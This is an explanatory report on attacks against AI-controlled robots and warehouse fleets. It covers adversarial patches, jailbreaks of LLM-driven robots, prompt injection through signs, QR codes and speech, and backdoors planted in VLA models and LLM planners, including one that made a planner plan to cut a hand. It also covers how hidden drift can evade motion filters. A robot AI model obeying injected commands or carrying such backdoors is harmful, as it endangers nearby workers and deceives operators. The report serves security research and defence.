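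Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, also attacked OpenVLA in LIBERO. A patch on the robot's arm made every run fail, and one that imitated a small object on the table made 75% of runs fail. Random noise of medium strength over the whole image also made 48% to 85% of runs fail, depending on the type of noise. The model is therefore fragile even without an attack, and a dirty lens or a faulty cable might cause some of the same failures as a patch.

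Images can also make a model stop acting and ignore later instructions, as *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes. The attack worked 76.2% of the time on average across three VLAs and four benchmarks, and one image could work with many instructions. A motionless arm is often safe, but not if it is holding a load over someone or if a person is telling it to move away.

In later work, the attacker needs to know less or uses an object that is harder to notice. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker sees only the start of a run. They report a significant drop in task success in simulation and on a real robot. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), the attacker uses only the model's outputs to design a patterned ball, then places it in the workspace.

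Taowen Wang's team used colourful patches, which an alert worker might notice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches that steer the robot towards an action the attacker chooses. Smooth, purposeful movement towards the wrong target is harder to recognise as an attack than wild swinging, for people and for software that checks for unusual motion.

### Words as commands

Words can also mislead a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. The first widely reported tests involved jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a language model stops following its safety rules. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes how an automated method called RoboPAIR jailbroke a self-driving model, a wheeled Jackal robot and Unitree's four-legged Go2. For the Go2, the attackers could only send prompts and read the replies.

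Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) applied such text attacks to VLAs. Their method uses the model's gradients, which requires white-box access, to choose the words that change its output most. According to *VLA-Risk*, a benchmark for misleading images and instructions, they showed that one altered instruction at the start of a run could give an attacker full control of the arm's movements over a long period. Yan and colleagues tried the same method on OpenVLA in simulation, with five runs per task, and the model failed in 79% of runs. They gave no failure rate for normal instructions, but Taowen Wang's team measured 23.5% for similar versions of the model. Adding meaningless text to the instruction, which requires no access to the weights, caused failure in 82% of runs. This suggests that the attack works more by confusing the model than by giving the attacker precise control.

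Instruction edits that a person might overlook have a weaker effect. In *SABER*, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to make small, plausible changes to instructions, with only black-box access to the controllers. Across six VLAs in LIBERO, task success fell by 20.6% and the robots took 55% more steps. Violations of the tasks' constraints, which matter more for safety than failed tasks, rose by 33%.

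*VLA-Risk* covers 296 scenarios and 3,784 runs, split between simulated robot arms and recorded driving scenes. In half of the benchmark, software adds misleading words to the camera image, such as the wrong label on an object. Mislabelling objects this way cut OpenVLA's success rate on simple tasks from 72.5% to 31%. When the robot did complete a task, it needed about 21 extra steps on average.

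The other half uses impossible instructions, such as asking for a cup that is both red and blue. *VLA-Risk* reports an average attack success of 64% for instructions and 39% for images, and concludes that false instructions do more damage, but the two figures measure different things. An image attack succeeds if the robot fails at a task it could normally do, while an instruction attack succeeds if the robot goes ahead when it should have refused. OpenVLA completed 82% of the spatial tasks with normal instructions and 71% with impossible ones, which the benchmark counts as an attack success of 87%. An attack would presumably also count as successful if the robot overlooked the contradiction and did the original job.

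Robots can also follow instructions written in their surroundings. A vision-language model processes the words on a sign together with its user's request, and may act on both. Researchers call attacks that exploit this "prompt injection". The CHAI study, summarized in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026), used misleading signs against models for drone emergency landing, aerial object tracking and self-driving, and against a real robotic vehicle. According to UC Santa Cruz (2026), the attack needs no access to the robot's software. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require experimenting on the target robot either. The attacker selects effective text offline and then looks for a place where the robot's camera will read it.

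Two public demonstrations in 2026 misled four-legged robots in this way. At the Black Hat security conference in August, a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 act aggressively using only input to its standard camera and microphone. The robot used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that nearby speech led the robot to choose more aggressive behaviour, and that a printed QR code made it run up and jump at a person. BT6 also described cases in which the robot ignored or delayed the operator's later commands. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how reliably.

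VicOne, a company that sells robot security, trained its own robot dog to raise its fists when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape when it saw a smiling woman. According to iThome, a researcher held a flyer with combat-related wording in front of the woman's picture, and the dog punched instead. It performed a learned movement correctly, but in the wrong situation. This was a single staged demonstration on VicOne's own model. The flyer also covered part of the picture, so the test would need to be repeated with a harmless flyer of the same size to show whether the words caused the change.

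### From simulation to real robots

Success in these tests depends heavily on where they took place and on what the attacker knew.

| Study | Test | Attacker's access | Failures without attack | Failures with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulated arm, patch | White-box | 23.5% | Up to 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA, real UR10e arm, patch | White-box | None, by selection | 43% |
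| Wang and colleagues | LLaRA, simulated arm, patch made for OpenVLA | Black-box | 10% on the easiest tasks, 66% on the hardest | Up to 16% and 76% |
| *VLA-Risk* | OpenVLA, simulated arm, false labels | Model's outputs | 27.5% | 69% |
| Lu and colleagues | Four VLAs, real Franka arm, camera signals | Black-box | 7 of 40 runs | 228 of 240 runs |

The failure rate caused by patches fell from 100% in simulation to 43% on a real arm. In the simulator, the researchers pasted the patch into the same place in the image every time. Liu and colleagues point out that a printed patch has to keep working when the distance, viewing angle or light changes, the camera adjusts its exposure, or the arm blocks the view. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities* also labels some simulator results "physical". The team designed those patches using recordings of real robots but tested them on simulated ones.

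Simulation can also understate the effect of sensor attacks. Lu and colleagues describe their simulated and real results as closely matched, but for π0 they were far apart. With strong false images from a projector, π0 still completed 91% of its tasks on average in simulation, but only 1 of 10 on the real arm. An engineer who relied on the simulation would have judged this robot much safer than it was. The researchers had adapted the models to the real arm with just one hour of demonstrations, which may have left them less robust.

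The attacker's knowledge of the model matters most for patches. When Taowen Wang's team tried their OpenVLA patches on another model, LLaRA, the failure rate rose by no more than about 15 percentage points at any level of difficulty. Hui Lu, Yu and colleagues say in *When Robots Obey the Patch* that most earlier patches fit one model too closely and fail in black-box tests. They designed their patches to work on models the attacker has never seen. Warehouse operators should not rely for long on keeping their model secret, since many commercial robots may start from the same few open-source models.

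Keeping a controller's design secret does little to protect it from lasers and other strong signals, because they destroy the image information that any controller would need to steer. Attacks that use signs also require little inside knowledge, because any model that can read text will read the signs.

All the tests in the table measured failed tasks, and none involved a person in the robot's path or a robot at work in a warehouse. A missed grasp and a blow to someone's head would each count as one failure, so a failure rate of 100% doesn't mean the robot would injure someone in every run.

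### Defences in the same studies

The easiest defence is to clean up the image before the model processes it. Wang and colleagues tried compressing the image, blurring it, reducing its number of colours and adding noise, but their patches still worked against most of these filters. They noticed that some patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, perhaps because OpenVLA had learned from pictures of a single robot at a time. They therefore suggest training on scenes with several robots. They also suggest checking whether the arm's joints could physically put it where it appears to be, but they did not test either idea.

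Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data, gave better results. Lu and colleagues used it against their camera attacks in simulation. Under moderate ultrasonic blurring, OpenVLA's success on spatial tasks rose from 0.2% to 56.8%. But when interference cut and misjoined the image, success on one set of tasks rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%. The training also lowered performance on clean images by about 3% on average. The researchers trained the models on the same six types of attack that they used in the test, so the results don't show whether the training helps against a new type.

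*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch that works without knowledge of the robot arm or the model's overall design, and a defence against it. The defence reduced the damage in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, but this does not show how well it would work on a real robot.

Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests made in words. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV-Jailbreak test and reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That result is strong for requests that break a safety rule, but it doesn't extend to a sign that sends a cart to the wrong dock or a patch that makes a robot's grasp fail, because neither breaks such a rule.

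BT6 concluded from its Go2 tests that engineers can no longer treat cameras and microphones as only sensors, because a robot can take what they pick up as an order. One remedy is to accept orders only through an authenticated channel and treat any other words the robot sees or hears as information about its surroundings. With a language-model planner, separate software can enforce this by checking each step of the plan against the operator's request, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) may not produce a plan to check.

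## How can harmful behaviour be hidden in a robot's model?

An attacker who can influence a model's training can add a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. In laboratory tests, backdoors have made robot arms miss objects, drop them, or carry out a task nobody requested. Unlike the attacks through cameras and microphones, a backdoor changes the model itself, sometimes long before the buyer receives the robot.

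### The two aims of a backdoor

Many robot models learn from demonstrations, which pair what the robot sensed with the action that an operator took. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can add some demonstrations in which the trigger is present and the action is the attacker's choice. In *AttackVLA*, a comparison of attacks on vision-language-action models (VLAs), Li and colleagues express the training goal as a sum of two errors, which in simplified form is

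minimise E_ordinary(π) + E_triggered(π)

E_ordinary measures how far the controller π departs from the correct actions on ordinary examples, and E_triggered measures how far it departs from the actions the attacker wants when the trigger is present. When both errors are small, the controller has learned its normal work plus one hidden task. A large network can achieve this because it can learn to respond differently to images with and without the trigger.

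The attacker needs both terms. *BadVLA* (2025), a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, compares its backdoor with two cruder methods. Those methods left the robot unable to complete any task, so a buyer would have rejected it on the first day.

### Why acceptance tests miss it

Buyers usually test a new robot by running it through its tasks and counting the successes. If the trigger turns up by chance in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never including it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90), and an attacker can choose a much rarer trigger. Even if the trigger appears once, it may cause only a single missed grasp, which would be hard to notice among the 40 or so other failures expected from a robot that normally fails 4% of the time.

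The overall success rate does little to reveal a backdoor either. *BadVLA* reports that, in the LIBERO simulator, untampered OpenVLA models completed 96.7% of tasks on average and backdoored ones 95.9%. If a buyer ran each version 500 times, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.2 percentage points. Most buyers also have no untampered version for comparison. Developers who watch the training may not notice anything. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentDrift* that the training error fell in the same way for clean and backdoored models.

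A trigger can be more specific than an object, so testers might miss it even if they place many different objects in front of the robot. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a backdoor that responded to a cup in one unusual position. In simulation, the robot failed at least 95% of its tasks when the cup was in that position and about 10% when it was in other positions.

### Bought-in models, outsourced training and shared data

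Few robot companies can train a large model from scratch. OpenVLA, for example, learned from 970,000 real-world demonstrations. Companies therefore depend on outside suppliers, who may control anything from the whole training process to a small share of the data.

An and colleagues consider an attacker who takes an open-source model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version. That one model could end up in many companies' robots. *BadVLA* considers a dishonest training service, which can change the data, the error measure and the training procedure while the customer sees only the finished model.

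An attacker who can only add recordings to a shared dataset has less control, but that may be enough to hide harmful behaviour in the model. Xu and colleagues tested this attack in simulation, assuming the attacker had no access to the model, and it worked with one altered demonstration per task, or about 2% of the data. The arm's path in these recordings differs only slightly from a correct one, so a person checking them by eye could easily accept them.

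The researchers planted all the backdoors in these papers themselves, and none of the papers reports finding one in a robot on the market.

### Making the robot fail or giving it another task

The *BadVLA* attack only makes the robot fail. The researchers first retrained the part of the model that processes images, so that adding the trigger greatly changed its internal description of the scene. They then froze that part and trained the rest of the model on ordinary data. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives a description unlike anything in its training, and its commands become unreliable. The arm sets off normally, but its errors build up and it misses the object. With the trigger in view, OpenVLA completed between 0% and 5% of its simulated tasks. As triggers, everyday objects worked about as well as an artificial patch.

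An attacker who uses this method can't choose what the arm does instead. Li and colleagues therefore built BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot perform a complete sequence of movements that the attacker chose. The trigger combined an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. They counted the attack as successful only if the robot performed that sequence, a stricter test than counting failures.

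In simulation, BackdoorVLA succeeded in 75% of triggered runs with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA and 48% with π0-fast, an average of 58.4%. The BadVLA attack caused failure in at least 98% of runs on average with each of the same models. The gap is partly due to the robots' own limits, because a robot has to be competent to carry out an attacker's task as well as its owner's. BackdoorVLA's average fell to 28% on long tasks with many steps, but the backdoored SpatialVLA also completed only 19% of those tasks when nobody attacked it.

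Li and colleagues also tested a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast in 200 trials. The ordinary task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained one backdoored model to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin when the trigger appeared, and another to put the chicken on the plate. The arm carried out the attacker's task in 50% of triggered runs and the ordinary task in 60% of runs. A buyer might well question a robot that fails at its ordinary task 40% of the time, although an untampered model could also struggle with these tasks.

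Another backdoor, TabVLA, opens the gripper when the trigger appears. It worked in 94% of simulated runs with π0-fast but in only 20% on the real arm, where a successful attack made the robot drop its load halfway. The adversarial patches were also less reliable outside simulation. None of these tests measured the danger to a person, which would depend on the load, the speed and where the person stood.

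The two teams disagree about whether words make good triggers. An and colleagues ruled them out because an untampered π0 ignored small changes to its instructions. But an attack can train a model to respond to a word it previously ignored. When Li and colleagues trained models with each kind of trigger, a phrase alone produced the chosen sequence in 67% of runs and an object alone in 46%. Engineers therefore need to consider triggers in both the camera images and the instructions.

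### Small errors that add up

*SilentDrift* describes a weakness in many VLAs that output movements in chunks. Each movement in the chunk is relative, such as "2 cm to the left of the present position", and the robot gets no visual correction until the chunk ends. If an attack adds an error δ_i to each of K movements, the total error at the end of the chunk is

E = δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_{K−1}

An error of 2 mm in the same direction in each of 10 steps moves the gripper 20 mm off course before the model processes another camera image. The arm's joint controllers do not correct this, because they are designed to follow commands accurately, and the commands are wrong.

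Small errors add up in full only when a robot combines relative movements with chunks of several steps planned from one image. If the commands gave absolute positions, a 2 mm error in each would leave the gripper 2 mm off. If the robot used relative movements but processed a new image after every step, and corrected a fifth of its deviation each time, it would be about 9 mm off after 10 steps and would never exceed 10 mm. Longer chunks allow more drift. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an error of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over 50 steps.

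One backdoor adds its error as the gripper approaches an object, so the result looks like an ordinary near miss. It was tested on two models in LIBERO. Without the trigger, the tampered VLA-Adapter completed 95.3% of tasks, compared with 96.6% before tampering. The trigger reduced its success by 93.2%. Results for π0 were similar. The attack became much more effective when the robot carried out movements in chunks of four instead of one at a time, and longer chunks increased the effect slightly further. It worked poorly if the trigger appeared just before the grasp, when too little time was left for the error to grow.

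The added error starts gradually, which Xu and colleagues argue would let it escape filters that look for sudden changes in speed or acceleration. Their main experiments did not include such a filter or a real robot. An abrupt version of the error did about as much damage, so the only purpose of the gradual start is to hide the attack.

An engineer can limit the drift by having the robot carry out only the first few movements of each chunk before it processes a new image. This takes more computing and does not remove the backdoor, so if the trigger is still in view, the model will add to the drift instead of correcting it.

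FlowHijack extends backdoors to models that generate smooth motion using flow matching. These models, such as π0, start with random numbers and refine them in small steps into a movement. The early steps set the general direction, and the later ones fill in the detail. An and colleagues tampered with the early steps, so the arm heads for the wrong place but still moves smoothly. They also trained the model to keep its usual speed during an attack. Without this training, the arm's speed fluctuated so much that a simple speed limit could have exposed the attack.

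They made two versions, one that drives the arm to a fixed position and one that shifts its movements slightly so that it misses. With triggers that blended into the scene, the two versions caused failure in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the set of tasks. The *BadVLA* method, adapted to π0, caused failure in as few as 11% of runs with the same triggers. An and colleagues tested the backdoored models on a real Franka arm with ten desk and kitchen tasks. They report that the models consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they give no percentages. In one case, the gripper stopped short of an ink bottle and missed it.

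### A planner that chose to cut a hand

A backdoor can also be hidden in a language model that plans a robot's actions. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025; presented at IROS 2026) demonstrated this in a common arrangement where many robots share one large language model on a server. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the shared model to its own work. The researchers put the backdoor only in the soft prompt, so an inspection of the shared model would not find it.

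Researchers tested seven open models as planners for household requests. When a request contained a trigger word, the planners produced between 97% and 100% of the harmful steps the researchers had chosen. They almost never produced harmful steps for ordinary requests. In a household simulator, the backdoored versions of five planners completed slightly more everyday tasks on average than the clean versions, so comparing success rates would not have raised suspicion.

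The researchers then connected a backdoored planner to a real UR5e arm on a mobile base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a model hand on a table. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the planner wrote six steps: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it and cut the hand. The first five steps would also suit a harmless plan for slicing the apple, but the last step named the hand instead of the apple.

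The planner decided what to cut, but other software moved the arm. That software had to accept a hand as something to cut, locate it and work out a path for the knife, and nothing in the demonstration stopped it. A cutting program that accepted only listed foods would have rejected the hand, and a robot without a cutting program could not have made the cut. A limit on force or a sensor that detects people might also have reduced the harm, regardless of the plan.

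The figures of 97% to 100% therefore refer to harmful plans, not injuries. Al Nahian and colleagues give no success rate for the real arm, and their demonstration shows only that a robot can carry out such a plan. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Shiqi Zhang, who told the university that "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots". The group has built PROTEA, a program that checks plans before the robot acts.

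Trying random words on a planner can expose a crudely made backdoor. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave one model ten arbitrary trigger words, it also produced harmful plans for unrelated words in up to 71.6% of tests. With computer-optimised triggers, this happened in only 2.5% of tests. A tester would need many more attempts to find a backdoor with optimised triggers, and would also have to recognise a harmful plan among the ordinary ones.

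### Attempts to remove the backdoors

Three of the teams tried to remove or block their own backdoors in simulation. None of the defences they tried both stopped the attacks completely and left the robot usable.

| Treatment | Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | FlowHijack, two sets of tasks | 100% and 73.3% | 67.7% and 55.6% |
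| Further training on new tasks | *BadVLA* | 97–100% on the original tasks | 71–100% on the new tasks |
| Strong JPEG compression of camera images | *BadVLA* | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Noise added to camera images | *BadVLA* | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Noise added to camera images | BackdoorVLA | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| Random changes to the instruction | BackdoorVLA | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| A language model that screens instructions | BackdoorVLA | 75.4% | 54.7% |
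| A protective sentence before each instruction | BackdoorVLA | 75.4% | 0% |
| Rejecting movements that end far from the target | FlowHijack, fixed position | 100% | 17.8% |
| Rejecting movements that end far from the target | FlowHijack, slight shift | 100% | 82.2% |

Fine-tuning, or further training, is the fix a buyer is most likely to apply, because companies often adapt a purchased model to their own tasks. It is a weak fix because clean demonstrations cover ordinary scenes without the trigger, so they don't directly correct the model's response to it.

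The 71% for *BadVLA* makes fine-tuning look more effective than it was. The paper calculates its attack score, apart from a cap at 100%, as

score = (1 − S_trig/S′_trig) × (S_ord/S′_ord)

where S_trig and S_ord are the backdoored robot's success rates with and without the trigger, and S′_trig and S′_ord are those of an untampered robot. In the case that scored 71.2%, the retrained robot completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks and the untampered one 98.3%. The ratio of these two figures is already 71.2%, so the first factor must be 1. The robot still failed every task when the trigger appeared, and the score fell only because the robot had become worse at its ordinary work.

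Compressing the images or adding noise removes fine detail, which can disrupt triggers that depend on exact pixel values. A mug still looks like a mug in a poor photograph. (The teams compressed the camera images and did not test whether compressing the model itself would remove a backdoor.)

A protective sentence stopped the BackdoorVLA attack entirely, but the robot also failed every ordinary task. Tests of a defence therefore need to measure both how many attacks it stops and how much work the robot can still do. A language model that screened instructions caught some triggers, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

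The check on where a movement ends was the most successful usable defence, and it hardly affected ordinary work. It blocked most attacks that sent the arm to a fixed position, but few of those that shifted it slightly, because a gripper can miss an object and still finish within the permitted 10 cm. The check also needs the target's location, which on a real robot would have to come from a source that the backdoored model cannot influence.

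Some backdoors have no external trigger that an input filter could detect. *Silent Sabotage* (Yang, 2026) describes a planner that becomes harmful after the robot performs a particular, rare sequence of its own actions. In simulations with several robots and language models, the attack almost always worked and could make the robot stop or collide with something. Yang planted the backdoor in the planner's instructions, so a check of the model's weights would not reveal it. An owner who verifies a robot's software therefore needs to check the planner's instructions and any soft prompts as well as the main model file.

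## What can one false message or hijacked robot do to a warehouse fleet?

One false message or hijacked robot can delay robots throughout a warehouse, because the fleet controller plans their routes together. It is less likely to cause a collision, since a vehicle with its own safety scanner should still stop for a person. But a hijacked robot can drive into an area that the controller has closed to protect someone, while reporting that it is somewhere else. Almost all the evidence on these attacks comes from simulation.

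### How a fleet controller plans routes

Warehouse robots have little room to pass each other. Ma and Koenig (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Buzzword Explained*, describe warehouses where storage takes up most of the floor and leaves only narrow corridors. Route planners must therefore decide which corridor each robot will use and when.

A common method divides the floor into square cells and time into steps. In each step, a robot either waits or moves to one of the four neighbouring cells. If p_i(t) is the cell that robot i occupies at step t, the planner applies two rules to every pair of robots i and j:

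p_i(t) ≠ p_j(t)

not both p_i(t+1) = p_j(t) and p_j(t+1) = p_i(t)

The upper rule keeps two robots out of the same cell. The lower one stops them from swapping cells, which would make them meet head-on.

Finding the best plan for all the robots at once is slow, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. On a floor with 100 free cells, one robot can be placed in 100 ways, but three robots can be placed in 970,200.

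A faster approach is to plan the robots' routes one after another with a reservation table. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalid and Min, 2026) does this in a simulated warehouse. The table records which cell each robot will occupy at each step, and each move between cells. The planner finds a route for one robot, enters it in the table, and then fits the next robot's route around the existing entries. The route of a robot near the end of the list therefore depends on every route planned before it.

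### How a false obstacle delays an unrelated robot

Suppose robots A, B and C work in aisles one robot wide, and the controller plans their routes in that order. A drives straight down its aisle and arrives at step 6. B passes through two crossings, and C goes through the second just behind B.

The controller then accepts a false report of an obstacle in A's aisle and replans all three routes from the start. A's shortest detour takes 8 steps and goes through crossing 1 at step 4, when B was due there. B waits one step, so it reaches crossing 2 at the time reserved for C, and C has to wait too.

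| Robot | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not on route, now step 4 | Not on route | Step 6, now step 8 |
| B | Step 4, now step 5 | Step 6, now step 7 | Step 8, now step 9 |
| C | Not on route | Step 7, now step 8 | Step 9, now step 10 |

C's route never touched the false obstacle or A's detour, but C still arrives late. The false obstacle has delayed the fleet by four steps in total. Like the old plan, the new one has no collisions, so a check for conflicting routes would find nothing wrong. Khalid and Min call this kind of spread a behavioural cascade.

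Real obstacles cause the same kind of delay. In *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025) ran seven real robots in a laboratory. Their server let a robot enter a shared cell only after the robot scheduled before it had reported leaving. When a person blocked one robot, another had to wait for it. They note that in extreme cases a single delay can spread through the whole fleet.

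They also ran 1,300 simulated experiments with 5 to 25 robots, in which an obstacle blocked one robot for seven seconds. In about two-thirds of them, the delay did not meet their software's criteria for making a new plan. For comparison, they also replanned at random moments. In two outlying cases, this made the delay noticeably worse because the new plan made another robot depend on the blocked one. A controller that replans at every report of an obstacle can therefore add to the disruption.

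The method stays safe under delays as long as the robots report truthfully. The laboratory server did not know where the robots were, and the robots could detect each other only when a bumper touched something. If a hijacked robot reported that it had left a cell while still standing in it, the server would send the next robot into that cell. Zahrádka and colleagues studied delays, not attacks, and did not test this case. Falsely reporting a cell as clear is more dangerous than falsely reporting it as blocked, because it removes a protection against collisions, while a false obstacle mostly wastes time.

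### What VDA 5050 covers

The German automotive association VDA and the engineering association VDMA jointly develop VDA 5050, the voluntary message standard for mixed fleets. VDA published version 3.0 in March 2026 as *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

The controller sends each robot an order listing the points on its route and the connections between them. It normally releases only the first part of the route. The robot must stop at the last released point unless the controller releases more, and the rest of the route is a preview that the controller can still change. The controller cannot edit a section after releasing it. It can cancel the whole order, but the wireless network might lose the cancellation message.

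The controller can also command a robot to immediately pause, cancel its order, load a new map or overwrite its estimate of its own position. It can also define zones that robots must not enter, may enter only with permission, or must cross below a set speed, though not every robot supports zones.

In return, each robot reports its state whenever something important changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The report covers the robot's remaining route, load, battery, errors and, if known, its position. It also shows whether an emergency stop is active and whether anything has entered the protective field, the area in which a safety-rated scanner makes the robot stop. A robot that plans its own path must also share that path.

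The VDA 5050 standard does not specify cybersecurity measures. Messages pass through a server called a broker, and VDA leaves the security of the connection to whoever configures the broker. A well-configured broker can encrypt the traffic, check each sender's certificate and restrict what each sender may publish. Version 3.0 helps a little by including a command to install a new certificate. But a warehouse with an unprotected broker can still fully comply with the standard.

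Robots check the orders they receive and reject any that are malformed, out of date or impossible to carry out, or that start too far from where the robot is. These checks catch mistakes and lost messages, but they don't show who sent the order, so an attacker's order that meets the same conditions would pass.

The standard also leaves out safety requirements and traffic control logic. The fleet controller's supplier decides how to prevent jams, and the vehicle's manufacturer and installer have to make it safe around people. The robot locates itself and follows the route. If the order gives it a corridor, it may leave its path to get round an obstacle, but must stay within the corridor.

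A robot that loses its connection keeps following its order until it reaches the last released point. Operators who discover an attack therefore can't stop the robots immediately by cutting the network connection. Releasing shorter sections would make the robots stop sooner, but would leave less time for the next order message to arrive. Wagner, Toenning and colleagues explain in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* that even a delay of about 50 milliseconds in an order message can make a robot brake, which slows the traffic behind it.

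### What control of the channel would give an attacker

An attacker who controlled the broker or the fleet controller could disrupt a warehouse using only valid commands, such as closing aisles, cancelling orders or sending many robots to the same place. Overwriting a robot's position could be more dangerous, because the robot would follow a route planned for a different part of the building until its software detected the mismatch. An attacker who altered only the robots' reports could hide a stray robot from the controller. These possibilities follow from what the commands do, and none of the studies in this section tested them on a working fleet.

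The vehicle's own obstacle detection should still prevent most collisions. Wagner and colleagues note that VDA 5050 messages are not part of the vehicle's low-level control loop. An order sets the route and the permitted speed, while software on the vehicle turns the wheels. If a safety-rated scanner can stop the vehicle without relying on that software, a false order cannot make the vehicle ignore a person the scanner detects. The scanner may miss someone outside its field of view, and it does not stop a badly placed load from falling.

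The channel may soon carry more direct commands. Wagner and colleagues propose an extension to VDA 5050, evaluated in simulation, that lets a person drive a stuck robot remotely by sending it 20 control commands a second. This would help staff clear blockages without walking among the robots, but it would also let an intruder steer a vehicle instead of only choosing its route.

The possible kinds of harm differ in seriousness and need different protection:

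| Harm | How a false message or hijacked robot could cause it | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost throughput | Robots wait or take detours because of a false obstacle | Checking the report before replanning every route |
| Blocked aisles | Robots queue at a closed zone or stop in a corridor | Staff who can move vehicles manually |
| Damaged goods | A robot sets down its load in the wrong place or at the wrong height | Sensors on the vehicle that check the load and the station |
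| Injury | A robot enters an area where someone is working and fails to detect them | A separate scanner and physical barriers |

A jam is mainly a business problem, but it becomes a safety problem if it blocks an escape route or brings staff into the robots' area to clear it. Engineers should therefore treat an attack on throughput as a possible danger to people, without counting every delayed robot as a near miss.

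### Using other robots to expose a hijacked one

A fleet controller usually checks a robot's progress by comparing its planned position with the position it reports. A hijacked robot can evade this check by continuing to report the planned positions after it leaves its route. Closed zones in VDA 5050 have the same weakness, because the controller relies on the robot to obey the closure and report any violation.

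*HOLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) studies plan-deviation attacks, in which an attacker tries to drive a hijacked robot into a forbidden area, such as one where a person is walking. The paper's defence, HoLA, has each robot report which other robots it can see. The controller compares these sightings with those expected from the plan, and an unexpected or missing sighting raises an alarm.

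Sightings alone are not enough, because an attacker who knows every robot's route can choose a path that no other robot will see. HoLA therefore also limits how much of the plan the controller announces in advance. Suppose a hijacked robot could reach the forbidden area unseen if its neighbour turns south at step 3, but would be seen if the neighbour turns north. If the controller has announced only the first two steps, the attacker can't tell whether the robot will be seen. Before each announcement, the controller checks that every possible forbidden trip carries this risk of discovery. If any trip doesn't, the controller shortens the announcement, to a single step if necessary.

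This gives a mathematical guarantee against a "stealthy" attacker, who leaves the route only when certain of escaping notice. Against a "bold" attacker, who takes the risk, HoLA can only improve the chance of detection. Wardega and colleagues measured the improvement in simulations on grids of 32 by 32 cells with 10 to 100 robots. When the controller relied on the robots' own position reports, it missed almost every forbidden trip by a bold attacker. With HoLA and 100 robots, it missed 22%.

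They also tested the two parts of the defence separately. When the controller announced one step at a time, it missed 80% of forbidden trips without sightings and 16% with them. When it announced more than 25 steps, the figures rose to about 94% and 64%. Sightings therefore work much better when the attacker knows little about where the other robots will go.

HoLA also protects better when more robots are on the floor, because a hijacked robot is seen more often. When the hijacked robot was never out of the other robots' sight for 15 steps, a bold attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. With gaps of 40 steps, it succeeded about 70% of the time. HoLA can fail completely when the hijacked robot is close to the forbidden area and far from the others. A small fleet, or a night shift with few robots running, would therefore get less protection. Wardega and colleagues suggest that fixed cameras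 could also provide sightings.

The simulation assumed that every robot always recognised another in a neighbouring cell. Real sensors sometimes miss a robot or mistake one for another, which would cause false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that hijacked robots do not coordinate. Two hijacked robots working together could support each other's false reports, and an attacker might hijack many at once through a flaw shared by every robot of one model.

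HoLA would fit VDA 5050 fairly well, since the standard lets the controller send an order without previewing the unreleased route. A broker could also restrict each robot to reading its own orders, which would hide other robots' routes from a hijacked one. The drawback would again be more braking if the next section of route arrives late.

### Checking a report before the whole fleet reacts

Khalid and Min (September 2026) studied a fleet operated by a language model, which assigns jobs and responds to incoming messages. In their scenario, the model receives a message that appears to come from a safety authority and lists cells blocked by obstacles, but all of those cells are free floor. Khalid and Min assume the model believes the message, so their results don't measure how often such a deception would succeed.

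Their method, Verify-Adapt-Hold, treats the report as provisional and never adds the obstacles to the trusted map. A second language-model program gives each robot one of three roles:

- **Verify:** The robot drives to a place from which it can see the reported cells.
- **Adapt:** The robot takes a detour around the cells that nobody has checked yet.
- **Hold:** The robot continues on its original route.

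A robot whose route crosses a reported cell can wait if another robot is going to inspect the cell. The program decides this based on how soon the first robot would reach the cell and how long the inspector needs. As soon as any robot sees that a cell is free, the planner shortens the detours around it. Inspection of cells on no robot's route can wait until the deliveries are finished or a robot can't complete its job.

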